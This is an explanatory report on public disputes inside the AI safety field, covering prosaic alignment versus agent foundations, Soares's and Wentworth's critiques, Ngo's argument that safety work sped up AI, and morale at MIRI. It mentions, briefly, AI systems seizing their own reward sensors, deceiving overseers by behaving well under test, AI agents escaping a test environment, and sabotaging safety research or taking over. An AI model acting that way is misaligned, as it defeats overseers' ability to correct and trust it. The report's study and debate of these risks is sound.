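# What internal criticism costs the AI safety field, and what it achieves

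## Who criticises whom in AI safety, and over what

AI safety research tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Much of the technical work is called alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what people intend and to keep doing it as the system grows more capable. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave a talk on how the parts of this work fit together, from inferring human preferences to verifying the properties of advanced systems.

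Interest in AI safety has grown quickly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but the field remains small. The research organisation FAR.AI held its largest alignment workshop so far in December 2025, and a little over 300 people attended, according to its post *AI in 2025*. In a field this small, critics often know the people whose work they criticise.

Some people in AI safety think most others in the field are working on the wrong thing, and since 2021 they have said so in public, at times harshly. This report uses "internal criticism" to mean public criticism of AI safety work or researchers by other people in the field.

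### Two ways of working

Prosaic safety research is experimental work on making current kinds of AI systems safe, without first seeking a new theory of intelligence. The word comes from Christiano, who asked in 2016 what would follow if people built artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) using known techniques, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* notes that research on this assumption is often concrete and empirical, because researchers can test techniques on existing systems. Christiano's version was more theoretical than the word now suggests, since he wanted methods that would keep working at very high capability.

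InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI presented in early 2022, is a typical product of the approach. Its predecessor GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of a text, so it would often continue a request instead of carrying it out. To fix this, OpenAI paid people to write good answers and trained the model to imitate them. The same people then ranked several of the model's answers to one request. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings and used its predictions as the reward in a further round of training. Ngo (2026) recalls in *What just happened?* that people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. A large part of the approach's appeal is that such results are measured on real systems, whatever they may imply about far more powerful ones.

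Agent foundations is theoretical research on what goals, agency and reasoning are. Its fullest early statement is a research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein (2014), *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. One problem in the agenda, which they call ontology identification, is how to find the things a goal refers to within a machine's own model of the world. Suppose you want to score a machine by how much diamond the world contains after it has acted. You can define diamond exactly, as an arrangement of atoms, but the machine's model may not contain atoms. It may represent everything in terms of quantum physics, or of something no human has thought of. Rewarding the machine for observing diamond doesn't help, because a capable machine could then earn a high reward by taking control of its own sensors.

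Working on that problem doesn't require training a model. The aim is to state precisely what a safe system would have to do, before anyone judges whether a practical design does it. Soares and Fallenstein compare the task with computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of all possible moves. No computer can build the whole tree, but programmers can use the description to understand what their practical shortcuts are approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description for intelligence in general.

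Both were working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded and where, for many years, most agent foundations research was done. Since 2024 MIRI has put more of its effort into policy and public communication. It is also the organisation best known for employing the pessimist critics, who hold that most current safety work misses the hard part of the problem. Many of them favour agent foundations. Most of their disputes with colleagues took place on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging, and on its sister site the Alignment Forum, where only admitted researchers can post.

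### The central disagreement

The dispute turns on whether experiments on present systems tell us how to make far more capable ones safe.

Soares and Fallenstein thought that experiments alone could not justify trust in a highly intelligent system. They cite a 2002 case in which two researchers used a search algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up oscillations from nearby computers. It could not have found this solution in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant. A system more intelligent than its designers would have many more such solutions available, so good behaviour in tests, plus a feeling that it will continue, is weak grounds for trust. Yudkowsky has since argued that researchers must train and test a system where failure is survivable,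 then rely on it where failure is not. A system clever enough to deceive its overseers might also behave well in tests in order to deceive them.

Christiano's case for prosaic work did not depend on the work being likely to succeed. In 2016 he thought that no one had a method ready to use, but he argued that the problem could be studied nearly as well then as once AGI existed. He also argued that it was unreasonable to be confident that the problem couldn't be solved, because that would require ruling out every method anyone might think of. And if someone did show that AGI built from present techniques could not be made safe, that would be among the most useful things the field could learn, since it would give AI developers a strong reason to agree on another path.

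This disagreement stems from another about how AI progress will go. Rohin Shah, one of the more hopeful researchers, tried to identify the difference in an exchange with Yudkowsky in late 2021. Shah expected AI systems to work by rules of thumb that gradually became less shallow. Yudkowsky, as Shah understood him, expected a sharper change when a system begins to plan towards goals in earnest. If Shah is right, working with each generation of systems partly prepares researchers for the next, but if there is a sharp change, what they learned before it may not carry over.

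Recent evidence gives both sides some support. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, published on Windows on Theory in March 2026, says that models have become better aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) describes its author's growing hope over about five years, in part because some earlier worries turned out not to apply to language models. It also guesses that the work is 10 to 20 per cent done and doubts that it will be finished in time. That summer, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environment, which the podcast Nonzero discussed in August as a warning shot. None of this decides the question, because someone who expects a sharp change at a higher level of capability also expects encouraging measurements before it, while someone who expects gradual progress can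 count the escape as the kind of early, survivable failure that researchers learn from.

### Colleagues, outcomes and companies

Criticism of colleagues' work, pessimism about the outcome, and criticism of AI companies are separate, although the same people tend to express all three. They are often confused, but a reply to one does not answer the others.

Pessimism about AI and criticism of the safety field don't always go together. In 2019 Christiano explained in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* why he was more optimistic than researchers at MIRI, but he also called the risk from AI large. Much of the world would have considered him a pessimist, yet he was the leading advocate of the research that the pessimist critics reject. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* predicts that the field will run out of time but credits it with real progress. Ngo accuses alignment researchers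 of having helped to speed up the AI race, which is about as serious an accusation as any made in the field, but he isn't confident that the acceleration was bad for the world.

According to Ngo, the alignment community published almost no criticism of companies before ChatGPT, partly for fear of alienating powerful people. This is one participant's recollection, and he offers it as both a confession and a finding. If he is right, a community that argued at length about research plans kept quiet about the companies where many of the researchers worked.

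Criticism of colleagues is harder to distinguish from criticism of a company when a safety team works inside that company. Writing that a laboratory's safety research is worthless criticises colleagues, while writing that the laboratory broke a promise or released a product too soon criticises their employer. Someone who means only to criticise the employer can easily publish something that the safety team will read as criticism of its own work. The rest of this section is about criticism of colleagues.

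### Criticism of the theorists

Prosaic researchers and their funders have also criticised the theorists, and began earlier. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder, gave MIRI a grant but publicly expressed strong reservations about its research. The following year the staff member who led Open Philanthropy's technical safety work published his doubts about a central part of the agent foundations agenda.

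One common objection to agent foundations is that intelligence may be too complicated for a theory like those in physics, in which case any theory simple enough to prove things about will rest on assumptions that no real system meets. Ngo, who now favours agent foundations, has answered that physics looked just as unpromising before Newton, though he grants that some subjects stay messy. Another complaint, and not only from opponents, is that little has come of the work so far. In 2026 an early contributor wrote that he saw little connection between the field and the AI systems now in development, and that he did the work because he loved it.

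Each side has told the other that its research is irrelevant. A theorist who accepts the prosaic researchers' complaint has wasted some effort, but a prosaic researcher who accepts the pessimist critics' complaint may have to conclude that the work did harm, by making dangerous systems more useful or by making people feel safer than they are.

### The word "doomer"

Outsiders often call the pessimist critics "doomers", but they use the word loosely. Nonzero's August 2026 episode has a segment on why two "AI godfathers", eminent scientists in the field, "went doomer". There, the phrase refers to a change of mind about the danger of AI, not to an opinion of alignment research. Hsu titled an interview with Ngo *Dreamers and Doomers*. Opponents of AI regulation use the word as an insult.

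Many of the people called "doomers" dislike the word, including some whom pessimist critics would not claim as allies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in a 2025 interview that being called a doomer made him angry. One objection is that the word treats an argument as a matter of temperament. It also suggests a belief that disaster is inevitable, which even Yudkowsky has not quite argued. He has written that nothing about the problem is impossible in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. He claims that without the textbook, and with only one chance to get it right, they are not on course to build one.

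### The main episodes, 2021 to 2026

- November 2021: MIRI begins to publish long debates between Yudkowsky and more hopeful researchers.
- April 2022: Yudkowsky posts "Death with Dignity", which takes it that humanity will almost certainly fail.
- June 2022: Yudkowsky posts a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, and Christiano answers with a list of where he agrees and disagrees.
- July 2022: Nate Soares of MIRI goes through his colleagues' research plans and says which of them miss the hard part.
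- August 2023: Charbel-Raphaël Segerie attacks most of the usual arguments for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.
- December 2024: John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, publishes a postmortem of the alignment field.
- October 2025: Max Tegmark, a physicist and campaigner on AI risk, divides the AI safety community into two camps.
- 2026: Ngo begins a series of posts on what went wrong in alignment over the past decade.

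### What criticism might cost, and what it might gain

Four possible costs come up often. Researchers who hear that their work is worthless may lose morale, and do it less well or give it up. Criticism may put off people who were thinking of joining the field. It may harm collaboration with machine learning researchers outside the community, if they are criticised in the same way or expect to be. The field may also lose credibility with officials, journalists and the public when they see its experts dismissing one another.

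The possible gain from criticism is that a researcher or funder moves to different work. This is only a gain if the new work is better than the old, and the two sides disagree about that for the same reasons they were arguing in the first place. Yudkowsky would see a move from language-model experiments to agent foundations as a success, while many of the people he criticises would see it as a loss.

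Most of the direct evidence on this is testimony. People can usually say how a post made them feel, but they are less reliable about why they changed jobs two years later, when the criticism was one influence among several. Those who decided against the field seldom leave any account of that decision.

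## What the critics argue, and why they say it in public

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, published on 12 July 2022, Soares (2022) reviewed about a dozen plans for making advanced AI safe and judged that few of them addressed the problem he expected to be fatal. Later critics have referred readers to the post instead of repeating its arguments.

### Plans that assume the hard part away

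Soares calls the problem the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will extend far beyond anything in its training, and that the good behaviour its developers trained into it won't extend as far. He compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but once people were clever enough, they invented birth control. So Soares asks how each plan would keep a system aimed at the intended goal through such a change.

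One plan, which he attributes to Owen Cotton-Barratt, is to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask a system whether it was planning to deceive them and, if so, how to fix it. Soares agrees that this would be useful but asks what would keep the system truthful after the turn. He returns to the diamond example from the agent foundations agenda: nobody knows how to build a system that will keep making diamond once its abilities have taken off. Truthfulness is much harder to define than diamond, because it depends on what listeners will come to believe and what the speaker may fairly leave out. Anyone who could keep a system truthful through the turn could already solve the simpler diamond problem, so Soares thinks the plan assumes the solution.

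Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is a more technical proposal. Developers would train a second system alongside the first to report what the first one knows, including whether it has begun to consider deceiving anyone. They would then train the bad behaviour away while it was still weak. Soares sees two difficulties. After the turn, much of the system's ability may come from something other than training, just as most of what people know today comes from their culture rather than their genes, and developers may then have no easy way to train the fault out. The reporting system may also become unable to interpret the first one. Soares imagines someone scanning animal brains throughout evolution, who has decoded the visual system rather well by the time of the primates but finds the same tools little help with a human thinking about topology. If the reporting system does keep up, it must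 itself be very capable, and developers would have to keep it honest through its own sharp turn, which brings them back to the truthfulness plan.

A member of the group that posed the ELK problem replied that Soares's criticism only amounted to saying ELK might be impossible, and that the discussion was too vague to show why. The same researcher acknowledged that Soares could reasonably find the group's own hopes too vague to engage with.

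Much depends on whether the sharp turn is real. If nearly all of a system's ability comes from training, developers have a chance to correct its goals at every step, because each step that makes it more capable can also make it better behaved. Soares presents this as the view of another colleague, Vivek Hebbar, and answers that it assumes the problem doesn't exist. He adds that Hebbar may not believe in the problem, which would be fine, but that disputing whether the problem exists is different from solving it.

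He did want more interpretability research, though he doubted that anyone was aiming high enough for it to solve the problem alone. He also praised John Wentworth's theory of natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds will tend to arrive at the same concepts. He thought the theory was probably false, but if it were true, it might let people find a particular concept inside an alien mind. He expected the most relevant work at his own institute to need another century at the pace of the previous decade.

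Soares described the alignment problem as normally hard and badly neglected. He saw a field full of contingency plans with no main plan. He would have thought the odds might be good if he had seen two hundred people pursuing a hundred largely unrelated approaches, each of which would solve a big part of the problem if it succeeded.

Most of the dialogues in the review are imaginary. Soares called everyone he criticised virtuous, and warned that he was probably misrepresenting people and had shown the text to only a few of them. The review is therefore weak evidence of what the named researchers believed. Soares mainly demands that a plan explain why good behaviour would survive a large gain in ability, and that demand still applies even if he got individual colleagues wrong. One of his imaginary opponents, a deliberately crude version of Richard Ngo or Rohin Shah, proposes to train the system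 carefully and hope for the best, and four years later Ngo himself was one of the field's harshest critics.

### Why tractable problems attract researchers

If Soares was right, many able people had chosen the wrong problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) blamed "streetlighting", or choosing problems because they are tractable rather than because solving them would solve the main problem. The name comes from the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth had hoped that the field would settle on shared methods and then move faster, but by the end of 2024 he thought streetlighting had come to dominate it.

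He didn't try to prove it, which he said would take hundreds of pages. He referred readers to his earlier series and to Soares's review for the arguments about particular plans. He asked what could make streetlighting so common.

His first answer is selection. Alice and Bob, two invented graduates, enter the field through a training programme or a short grant. Alice spends a few months on ELK, while Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. Alice learns why ELK is hard, sees correctly that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob gets some small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. It is very hard to measure whether his work makes humanity more likely to survive, but easy to see that he has produced something. As this repeats with other researchers, most of the people left in the field are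 working on easy things.

Wentworth thinks companies select in a similar way. He imagines a chief executive called Sam who wants to win the race to AGI and also needs a safety strategy. Sam talks to two thinkers, Eliezer and Paul (Wentworth says he chose the names for no particular reason). Eliezer's view of the problem rules out racing, while Paul's, read generously, might sometimes allow it. The company therefore adopts a version of Paul's view that is even friendlier to racing than what Paul believes.

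Selection of this kind surely happens, but as Wentworth points out, it would produce the same pattern if the tractable problems were the right ones. The model can explain why prosaic safety research is popular, but it gives no reason to think the research is useless. Wentworth still needs his arguments about particular plans to show that. In a later review of *The Field of AI Alignment* on LessWrong, one reader wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability. The reader also cited a comment by Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, that in many fields most work is predictably poor and a few people do good work anyway. By that standard, Wentworth was asking more of alignment than many fields achieve.

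Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything, because he sees newcomers turn away from hard problems without any push from funders. Carol, another invented researcher, is reading about ELK when she notices that a capable system could tamper with the sensors its developers rely on. The developers might then never learn that anything was wrong, and would have no signal to help them correct it. She briefly wonders whether a solution could work without trustworthy sensors, but she sees nowhere to start, flinches, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards, she might say that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, or that her work will help with near-term AI, which can then deal with the harder part. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't justify her choice at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

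It is hard to say what would count against this account. According to Wentworth, someone who has flinched will always find another rationalisation, so he cannot tell a researcher with a good reason for working on an easier problem from one with an excuse. Besides his own observations, he mentions a workshop where people tried to solve levels of a puzzle game on the first attempt. As he understands it, they very reliably made up assumptions to simplify the puzzle. That is some evidence that people make up simplifying assumptions, but not that prosaic researchers are doing so.

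He proposes recruiting different people. He thought most newcomers had come through student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and were fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He thinks progress on the core problems takes roughly the skills of a physicist a few years past a doctorate. The doctorate itself doesn't matter to him, and he has only a first degree, but he had tried training people and found no substitute for years of technical study. He had met suitable people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, where participants faced with a hard problem seemed to see ways to approach it.

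The same critical reviewer objected that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of one training programme's participants. The reviewer also reported that even the ILIAD crowd was split, with one theorist complaining that Wentworth made little effort to understand what he criticised. Another reviewer thought Wentworth had correctly identified recruitment through effective altruism as a problem. Neither the reviewers nor Wentworth offered figures on who makes progress on what.

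He also wanted the physicists to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that they would get encouragement for work on the core problems and less for other work. He thought this might happen by itself, since people who work on those problems like to talk to each other. But his own selection model implies that a separate community would have its own idea of what counts as progress, and that its members would reward each other for work that outsiders found hard to assess.

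The more favourable reviewer had a further reservation about Wentworth's view that researchers should start from the problem that has to be solved and confront it directly. The reviewer thought that people with developed research taste could also do great alignment work by following their curiosity, and that defining the field by a single problem was a mistake. Ngo largely agrees, and this view explains much of what he says about the past decade.

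### How safety work came to speed up AI

Ngo worked on safety at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020 and joined OpenAI in 2021. In *What just happened?*, the second post in his 2026 series, he argues that safety researchers had an enormous influence on AI, mostly in the direction they had meant to avoid. The stated plan was to advance alignment faster than capabilities (what AI systems can do), but he thinks the two became almost impossible to tell apart at the three leading companies.

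Much of Ngo's evidence concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to make InstructGPT follow requests. Christiano and others justified RLHF as a first step towards scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on work that people can't easily check. Ngo says the later steps rarely followed, while RLHF helped turn language models into products.

Ngo tells a similar story about WebGPT, a version of GPT that could browse the internet. As he remembers it, a senior OpenAI researcher justified the project partly as alignment work, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several safety-minded researchers joined. ChatGPT then reused much of its code. Someone on the team around that time described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

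Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, persuaded colleagues at DeepMind to take large language models seriously. He helped start the company's first such model in 2020 and then led development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic's first paper described building a general-purpose assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly. Ngo finds this absurd because the company was creating the thing it then proposed to align.

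People defended this kind of work with an argument about overhangs. Suppose AI developers could make systems much more capable just by spending more, but haven't done so. When they do, progress may be dangerously abrupt, so it could be safer to use up the easy gains early. Ngo objects that everyone applied this argument to whatever they already wanted to speed up, and assumed that some other shortage would hold progress back later. As safety researchers found reasons to accelerate one input after another, fewer shortages were left.

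A commenter answered that Ngo had misread the argument. The argument was that early work would bring powerful AI sooner, but that systems would then improve more slowly once they were close to dangerous, because less computing hardware would exist at that point, and that those months are especially valuable for research and politics. Another commenter accepted the logic but thought events had weakened the argument, since the most dangerous period now seemed likely to coincide with the steepest growth in spending on hardware.

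Much of Ngo's history relies on his memory and what others have told him, and he has already revised some of it. He had contrasted researchers who held back dangerous ideas with Dario Amodei, who he said was unwilling to hold back a paper showing how language models improve with scale. He withdrew the claim after commenters said OpenAI had delayed that paper by about six months. Someone else pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised one of OpenAI's early RLHF papers at the time, at least for measuring how far its method could go before it broke down. Ngo called this surprising and useful, and said it moved him a little towards thinking RLHF had been a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

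Other evidence supports him. Someone who had worked on *Safetywashing*, a study of safety benchmarks, reported in the comments that about half of those tested were highly correlated with general capability. A researcher can therefore improve many "safety" scores just by making a model more capable. A more capable model may be safer in some respects, so the scores still have some value, but the word "safety" is a poor guide to what a project will do.

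### Did the harm outweigh the benefit?

One of the longest replies to *What just happened?* came from Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team. He recognised himself in it and said he would have made the same choices in Christiano's position. He agreed that he should change his own choices if Christiano's had made things worse, but he didn't think Ngo had shown that they had.

Many of the faults that annoy a company's customers are alignment faults, so Marks thinks that nearly any progress on alignment will make AI more profitable and speed up its development. That acceleration therefore has to be weighed against the benefits. He can imagine the present being much worse. Current systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't. They also write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor, and they are somewhat useful for work that can't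 be scored automatically, such as investigating how another AI system behaved. He gives earlier safety work part of the credit, though he concedes that the arguments about overhangs look bad or half-baked in retrospect.

He also set out the plan that Ngo would have to refute, in which each generation of AI must not take over and must help people make the next generation safe. If that plan has any chance of working, small improvements matter a great deal, because a model slightly less inclined to sabotage safety research makes its successor more likely to be safe. Windows on Theory expresses some of the same optimism about recent models, but still lists robustness against deliberate attack among the problems that nobody has fully solved.

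Ngo replied that nobody has a reliable measure of how close a takeover is, so a company can keep believing this plan works until it fails. He agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of that to luck. He declined to give the estimate Marks wanted because it would require comparing the real world with imaginary ones, which he thinks no one can do reliably.

They also disagreed about what good science looks like. Marks defended Christiano's decision to try RLHF before more ambitious methods such as debate, because if researchers skip the simple method and debate then seems to work, they can't tell whether the debating helped or ordinary human ratings would have done as well. He thought Ngo was too confident of his ability to recognise real progress without practical tests. Ngo answered that asking only whether a method works yields very little information. He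 would like people to study debate out of interest, as Darwin studied beetles, and he expects them to discover things that a search for working methods would miss.

The exchange was friendly and produced some agreement. Marks gave the analogy of an engineer who makes weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this will also help the army fight. Ngo liked the analogy and extended it by imagining a group in 1905 that warns of a coming world war, inspires several governments to set up weapons laboratories, and then sends its own members to work there on better targeting. Soon nobody can tell which members are sincere. Marks told readers that helping their favourite AI company go faster was very unlikely to be the best way for them to improve the world. He recommended several independent and government organisations, as well as the companies' safety teams.

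Another commenter supported Ngo with an argument he hadn't made, based on Wei Dai's distinction between problems that are easy for companies to see and problems that aren't. On this view, companies will eventually fix the visible problems because they can't sell a product that misbehaves in obvious ways. Safety researchers who fix them early gain little and have less time for problems that no company has a reason to notice. The reply was that a problem can be visible enough for a company to fix without alarming governments enough for them to call a halt, so the world can't count on having time to deal with it later.

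The most direct objection to Ngo came from a commenter who thought alignment research had done more good than harm. The people Ngo criticises mostly agree that acceleration is bad in itself but believe other effects outweigh it, so to show they were wrong by their own standards, he has to say how large the harm was. Estimates are scarce, though one commenter guessed that the acceleration was two to four years at most. Ngo granted that he couldn't show the harm exceeded the benefits. He argued that the field had accepted a great many rationalisations, and that people who wouldn't question an employer or a friend couldn't expect others to trust their calculations. He proposed that readers treat any argument from hard-to-check hypotheticals as a rationalisation unless the person making it has shown a lot of integrity. His critic preferred a community in which people do their honest, imperfect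 best to weigh consequences, and thought Ngo's rule would forbid too many good projects.

A third participant suggested a narrower accusation. Some people had said they would advance alignment faster than capabilities, had then mostly advanced capabilities, and now said that having the right people in charge would make up for it. Whatever the effect on the world, others should trust them somewhat less for changing their story. The evidence supports this part of Ngo's case best, although it applies to particular leaders and projects much more than to safety research as a whole. To support his claim that the mainstream approach has failed, Ngo would need to do the accounting that he refuses to do.

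### Why private argument seemed insufficient

Wentworth's model gives one reason to criticise in public rather than privately among colleagues. If funding and recruitment favour tractable problems, persuading one researcher to stop working on them achieves very little, because the same pressures will soon produce another. It is more useful to reach the people who recruit and fund researchers, and newcomers who haven't yet chosen a problem. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth tells the researchers he is criticising that they are not his intended audience, and apologises for it. Ngo writes for readers who are deciding whom to work for and whom to fund. He says he is trying to influence a few people who could think clearly if they had more independence from the community, rather than the community as a whole.

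Soares had a more personal reason. He had tried to explain himself and believed it hadn't worked. He had argued with Cotton-Barratt in person about why truthfulness would survive a sharp turn. He was especially frustrated with colleagues who said they would change their minds once language models proved unexpectedly hard to align. He had told them repeatedly that his view predicted little further warning of that kind, and felt they hadn't heard him.

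The one real exchange he reproduces doesn't quite fit this description. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman were working on image classifiers that detect ambiguity in their training data and refer unclear cases to a human. If every smiling face in the training set has the word "happy" written on it, for example, the data doesn't show whether the classifier should look for the smile or the word, so it might refer a smiling face labelled "sad" to a human. Soares thought this was worth doing but couldn't see how it would help to direct an AGI. Gorman replied that his account of the problem was excellent and that aligning AGI wasn't just a larger version of making today's systems robust. She still thought some of the methods might carry over, and that researchers had to begin with something they could study. A public post may find new readers, but it won't do any better at persuading someone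 who, like Gorman, already understands the argument and disagrees.

There is stronger evidence from inside the companies. A researcher who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team wrote in the comments on *What just happened?* that they had told everyone involved that looking things up online was obviously not a good reason to expect WebGPT to help with safety. The project went ahead. Ngo understands that Christiano internally opposed scaling up language models, which also went ahead. Both raised their objections with the right people, who were free to ignore them. Outsiders couldn't help because they didn't know that the researchers whose names made the work look safe had doubts about it.

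### Who is afraid to criticise whom

Ngo thinks this kind of silence did lasting damage. Christiano had been right about several things, including that AI would advance more gradually than Yudkowsky originally predicted, and people counted this in favour of OpenAI, where he worked. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's time there. Ngo says that he and most of their colleagues did no better. He complains that outsiders can't tell an employee who approves of the company from one who would never criticise it.

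Ngo's most convincing evidence is about himself. Before ChatGPT appeared, Adam Shimi published a post about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies. Ngo returned to the post in 2026 and found that he had voted strongly against it, he thinks because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. He also remembers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress would be safer because it would reduce the overhang in computing power. Ngo avoided the thought that Altman might not mean it. He accepted that possibility only when he heard that Altman wanted to raise huge sums to build chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power.

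At DeepMind the pressure was partly formal. A former member of its communications and policy staff, who started in 2018, recalled in the comments that the company monitored everything its employees said in public, and that anyone who caused controversy could expect a stern email or a meeting. Staff advised researchers to answer questions about extinction by calling it science-fiction alarmism, and then changing the subject to medicine or climate. Relaxing this took months of internal argument. The resistance came from middle managers who didn't think AGI was near, not from the top of the company, and it faded as safety became respectable. The commenter still felt unable to say much about how DeepMind staff had regarded other laboratories, and attributed this to training and caution that hadn't worn off.

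Ngo and Marks give conflicting accounts of Anthropic, though both may be accurate. Ngo wrote that no employee had yet publicly resigned over the company's decision to compete at the frontier, and he took this as a sign that people had gradually adjusted to it. Marks reported that the company's leaders were generally reasonable about requests from safety staff and responded to good arguments. He has a policy of not publicly denouncing or cheering for groups, because he wants readers to take his technical statements at face value. His policy shows that an employee can keep quiet for reasons other than fear, so counting public critics won't reveal how many people are afraid.

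Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, doubted that fear was the main reason people keep quiet. In his experience people seldom decide to keep a damaging opinion to themselves. Money and status change what they believe until the convenient course seems harmless or even helpful, and clever people just come up with better justifications. He would therefore rather change the incentives than ask individuals for repeated sacrifices, which he thinks most people can't keep up. His own group had held back ideas that might have made AI more capable, and got almost no credit for it. Ngo agreed with much of this but thought a few visible examples of integrity could make it easier for others.

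Kulveit also noticed that the critics who get a hearing tend to have worked at the companies first. Ngo's leading example of integrity is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and then warned the public about it. Kulveit pointed out that someone with more foresight would never have joined, and then hardly anyone would have listened to them. Ngo accepted that this applied to him too, since he was recommending independence while having money and prestige from his time at OpenAI. Another commenter observed that his contrarian posts had brought him plenty of approval on LessWrong, where a history at an AI company can now count against a person. Speaking out is riskier for people who still need a salary or a grant. One participant suspected that junior researchers don't even dare to tell a mentor or funder that they would like six weeks to understand why a project matters, though he guessed that most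 mentors would be pleased to hear it.

Nearly all of this testimony is about employees and companies, or about followers and leaders. It is good evidence that the field said too little in public about OpenAI, but weaker evidence that researchers were afraid to criticise each other's research plans, since Soares had done so by name in 2022. Ngo also claims that open criticism would have stopped alignment research from turning into capabilities research. This argument relies on a hypothetical that is hard to check, which is the kind of argument he asks others to distrust.

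Ngo wants colleagues to say publicly which beliefs their big decisions depend on, and to admit it when one of those beliefs turns out to be false. He prefers individuals to do this in their own names, because nobody in particular has to answer for a group statement. For instance, if Amodei had said openly that Anthropic didn't intend to advance the frontier, employees and outsiders could have challenged him when it began to. Ngo gives Christiano some credit for publishing a retrospective on RLHF, although he finds it defensive. He counts Yudkowsky among the influential figures who have published no such account of their own decisions.

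## What dismissal does to researchers' morale

The best-documented cases of lost morale in AI safety come from private conversations. In 2023 several people who had worked with Nate Soares, or discussed research with him, described how the experience had affected them, and he replied at length. The evidence about public criticism is thinner, and is mainly comments readers left in 2022 under Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" and under Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky's later list of reasons to expect disaster.

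Someone who hears that their work is worthless may come to believe it. They may still value the work but stop talking about it for fear of looking foolish in public. Or they may never try an idea because they assume someone better would already have had it if it were any good. Observers can't tell these reactions apart because the researcher is silent in each case.

### A year of research at MIRI

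*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a written conversation on LessWrong, describes Kwa's year at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023. He worked full-time until March and part-time after that, on a small team under Vivek Hebbar, whose views Soares had discussed in his July 2022 review of alignment plans. The team first tried to characterise the sharp left turn, and later to understand goal-directed thinking in an idealised form. Soares advised them for about four hours a day, one week in every six. Most of the time, the team took up a problem, found it intractable or irrelevant, and dropped it after a few days or months.

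Kwa said that Soares became visibly distressed and sad when he thought someone had misunderstood something or taken a mistaken approach. The team learned to disagree with him less as a result. Kwa had many disagreements with Soares and thought Soares could probably change his mind about some of them, but Kwa was too afraid to raise them all because he expected Soares would stop talking to him out of despair.

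Kwa also lost months to a misunderstanding. Frustrated by the lack of concrete problems, he asked what research outside the main project Soares would approve of, and they came up with two ideas. One was to build a system that could solve Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, in a way people could inspect. The other was to understand how neural networks transfer a style. Kwa worked on these on and off without much progress. When he went back for advice, he learned that Soares had never been excited about either.

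Soares remembered telling Kwa that he didn't see how such projects would help, but that Kwa should go ahead if he thought he could learn from them. Following one's own curiosity was part of the method Soares was trying to teach. He added that if he could see a way to solve alignment with experiments on a small language model, he would be doing them himself. The two accounts are compatible. Kwa, a beginner, seems to have mistaken a senior researcher's permission for approval, and to have been discouraged when he learned otherwise.

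Soares thought that without some missing context, the ordinary drawbacks of his arrangement with Hebbar would look like careless mistakes. He had never offered to be a mentor. Hebbar had asked him, and he was happy to provide money but reluctant to give much of his own attention. They settled for occasional meetings, which Soares called a sad and grudging attempt.

Kwa's colleagues had different experiences with the same mentor, Soares. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, told Bird Concept and colleagues that he had learned more in the past six months than in any other period of his life. He especially valued how Soares pointed out where their research was going wrong. Kwa's complaint about concrete problems puzzled him, because he thought they were there to learn how to turn a vague confusion into a concrete problem. Kwa answered that people learning a skill should probably succeed at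 least half the time, that the team was nowhere near that, and that failing so often was also less fun. Hebbar was still pursuing a direction that he said he wouldn't have found without Soares.

Peter Barnett's view fell between Kwa's and Gillen's. He was disappointed with the results but felt much less of an idiot about alignment than he had a year earlier. He had come to understand how Soares saw the problem, and if Soares was right, hardly any other technical research would help. Barnett was now trying to work out whether he believed this, and whether the technical problem was so hard that he should turn to communication and politics. His doubts about technical work came from understanding Soares's argument well, so a change in Soares's manner would not have removed them.

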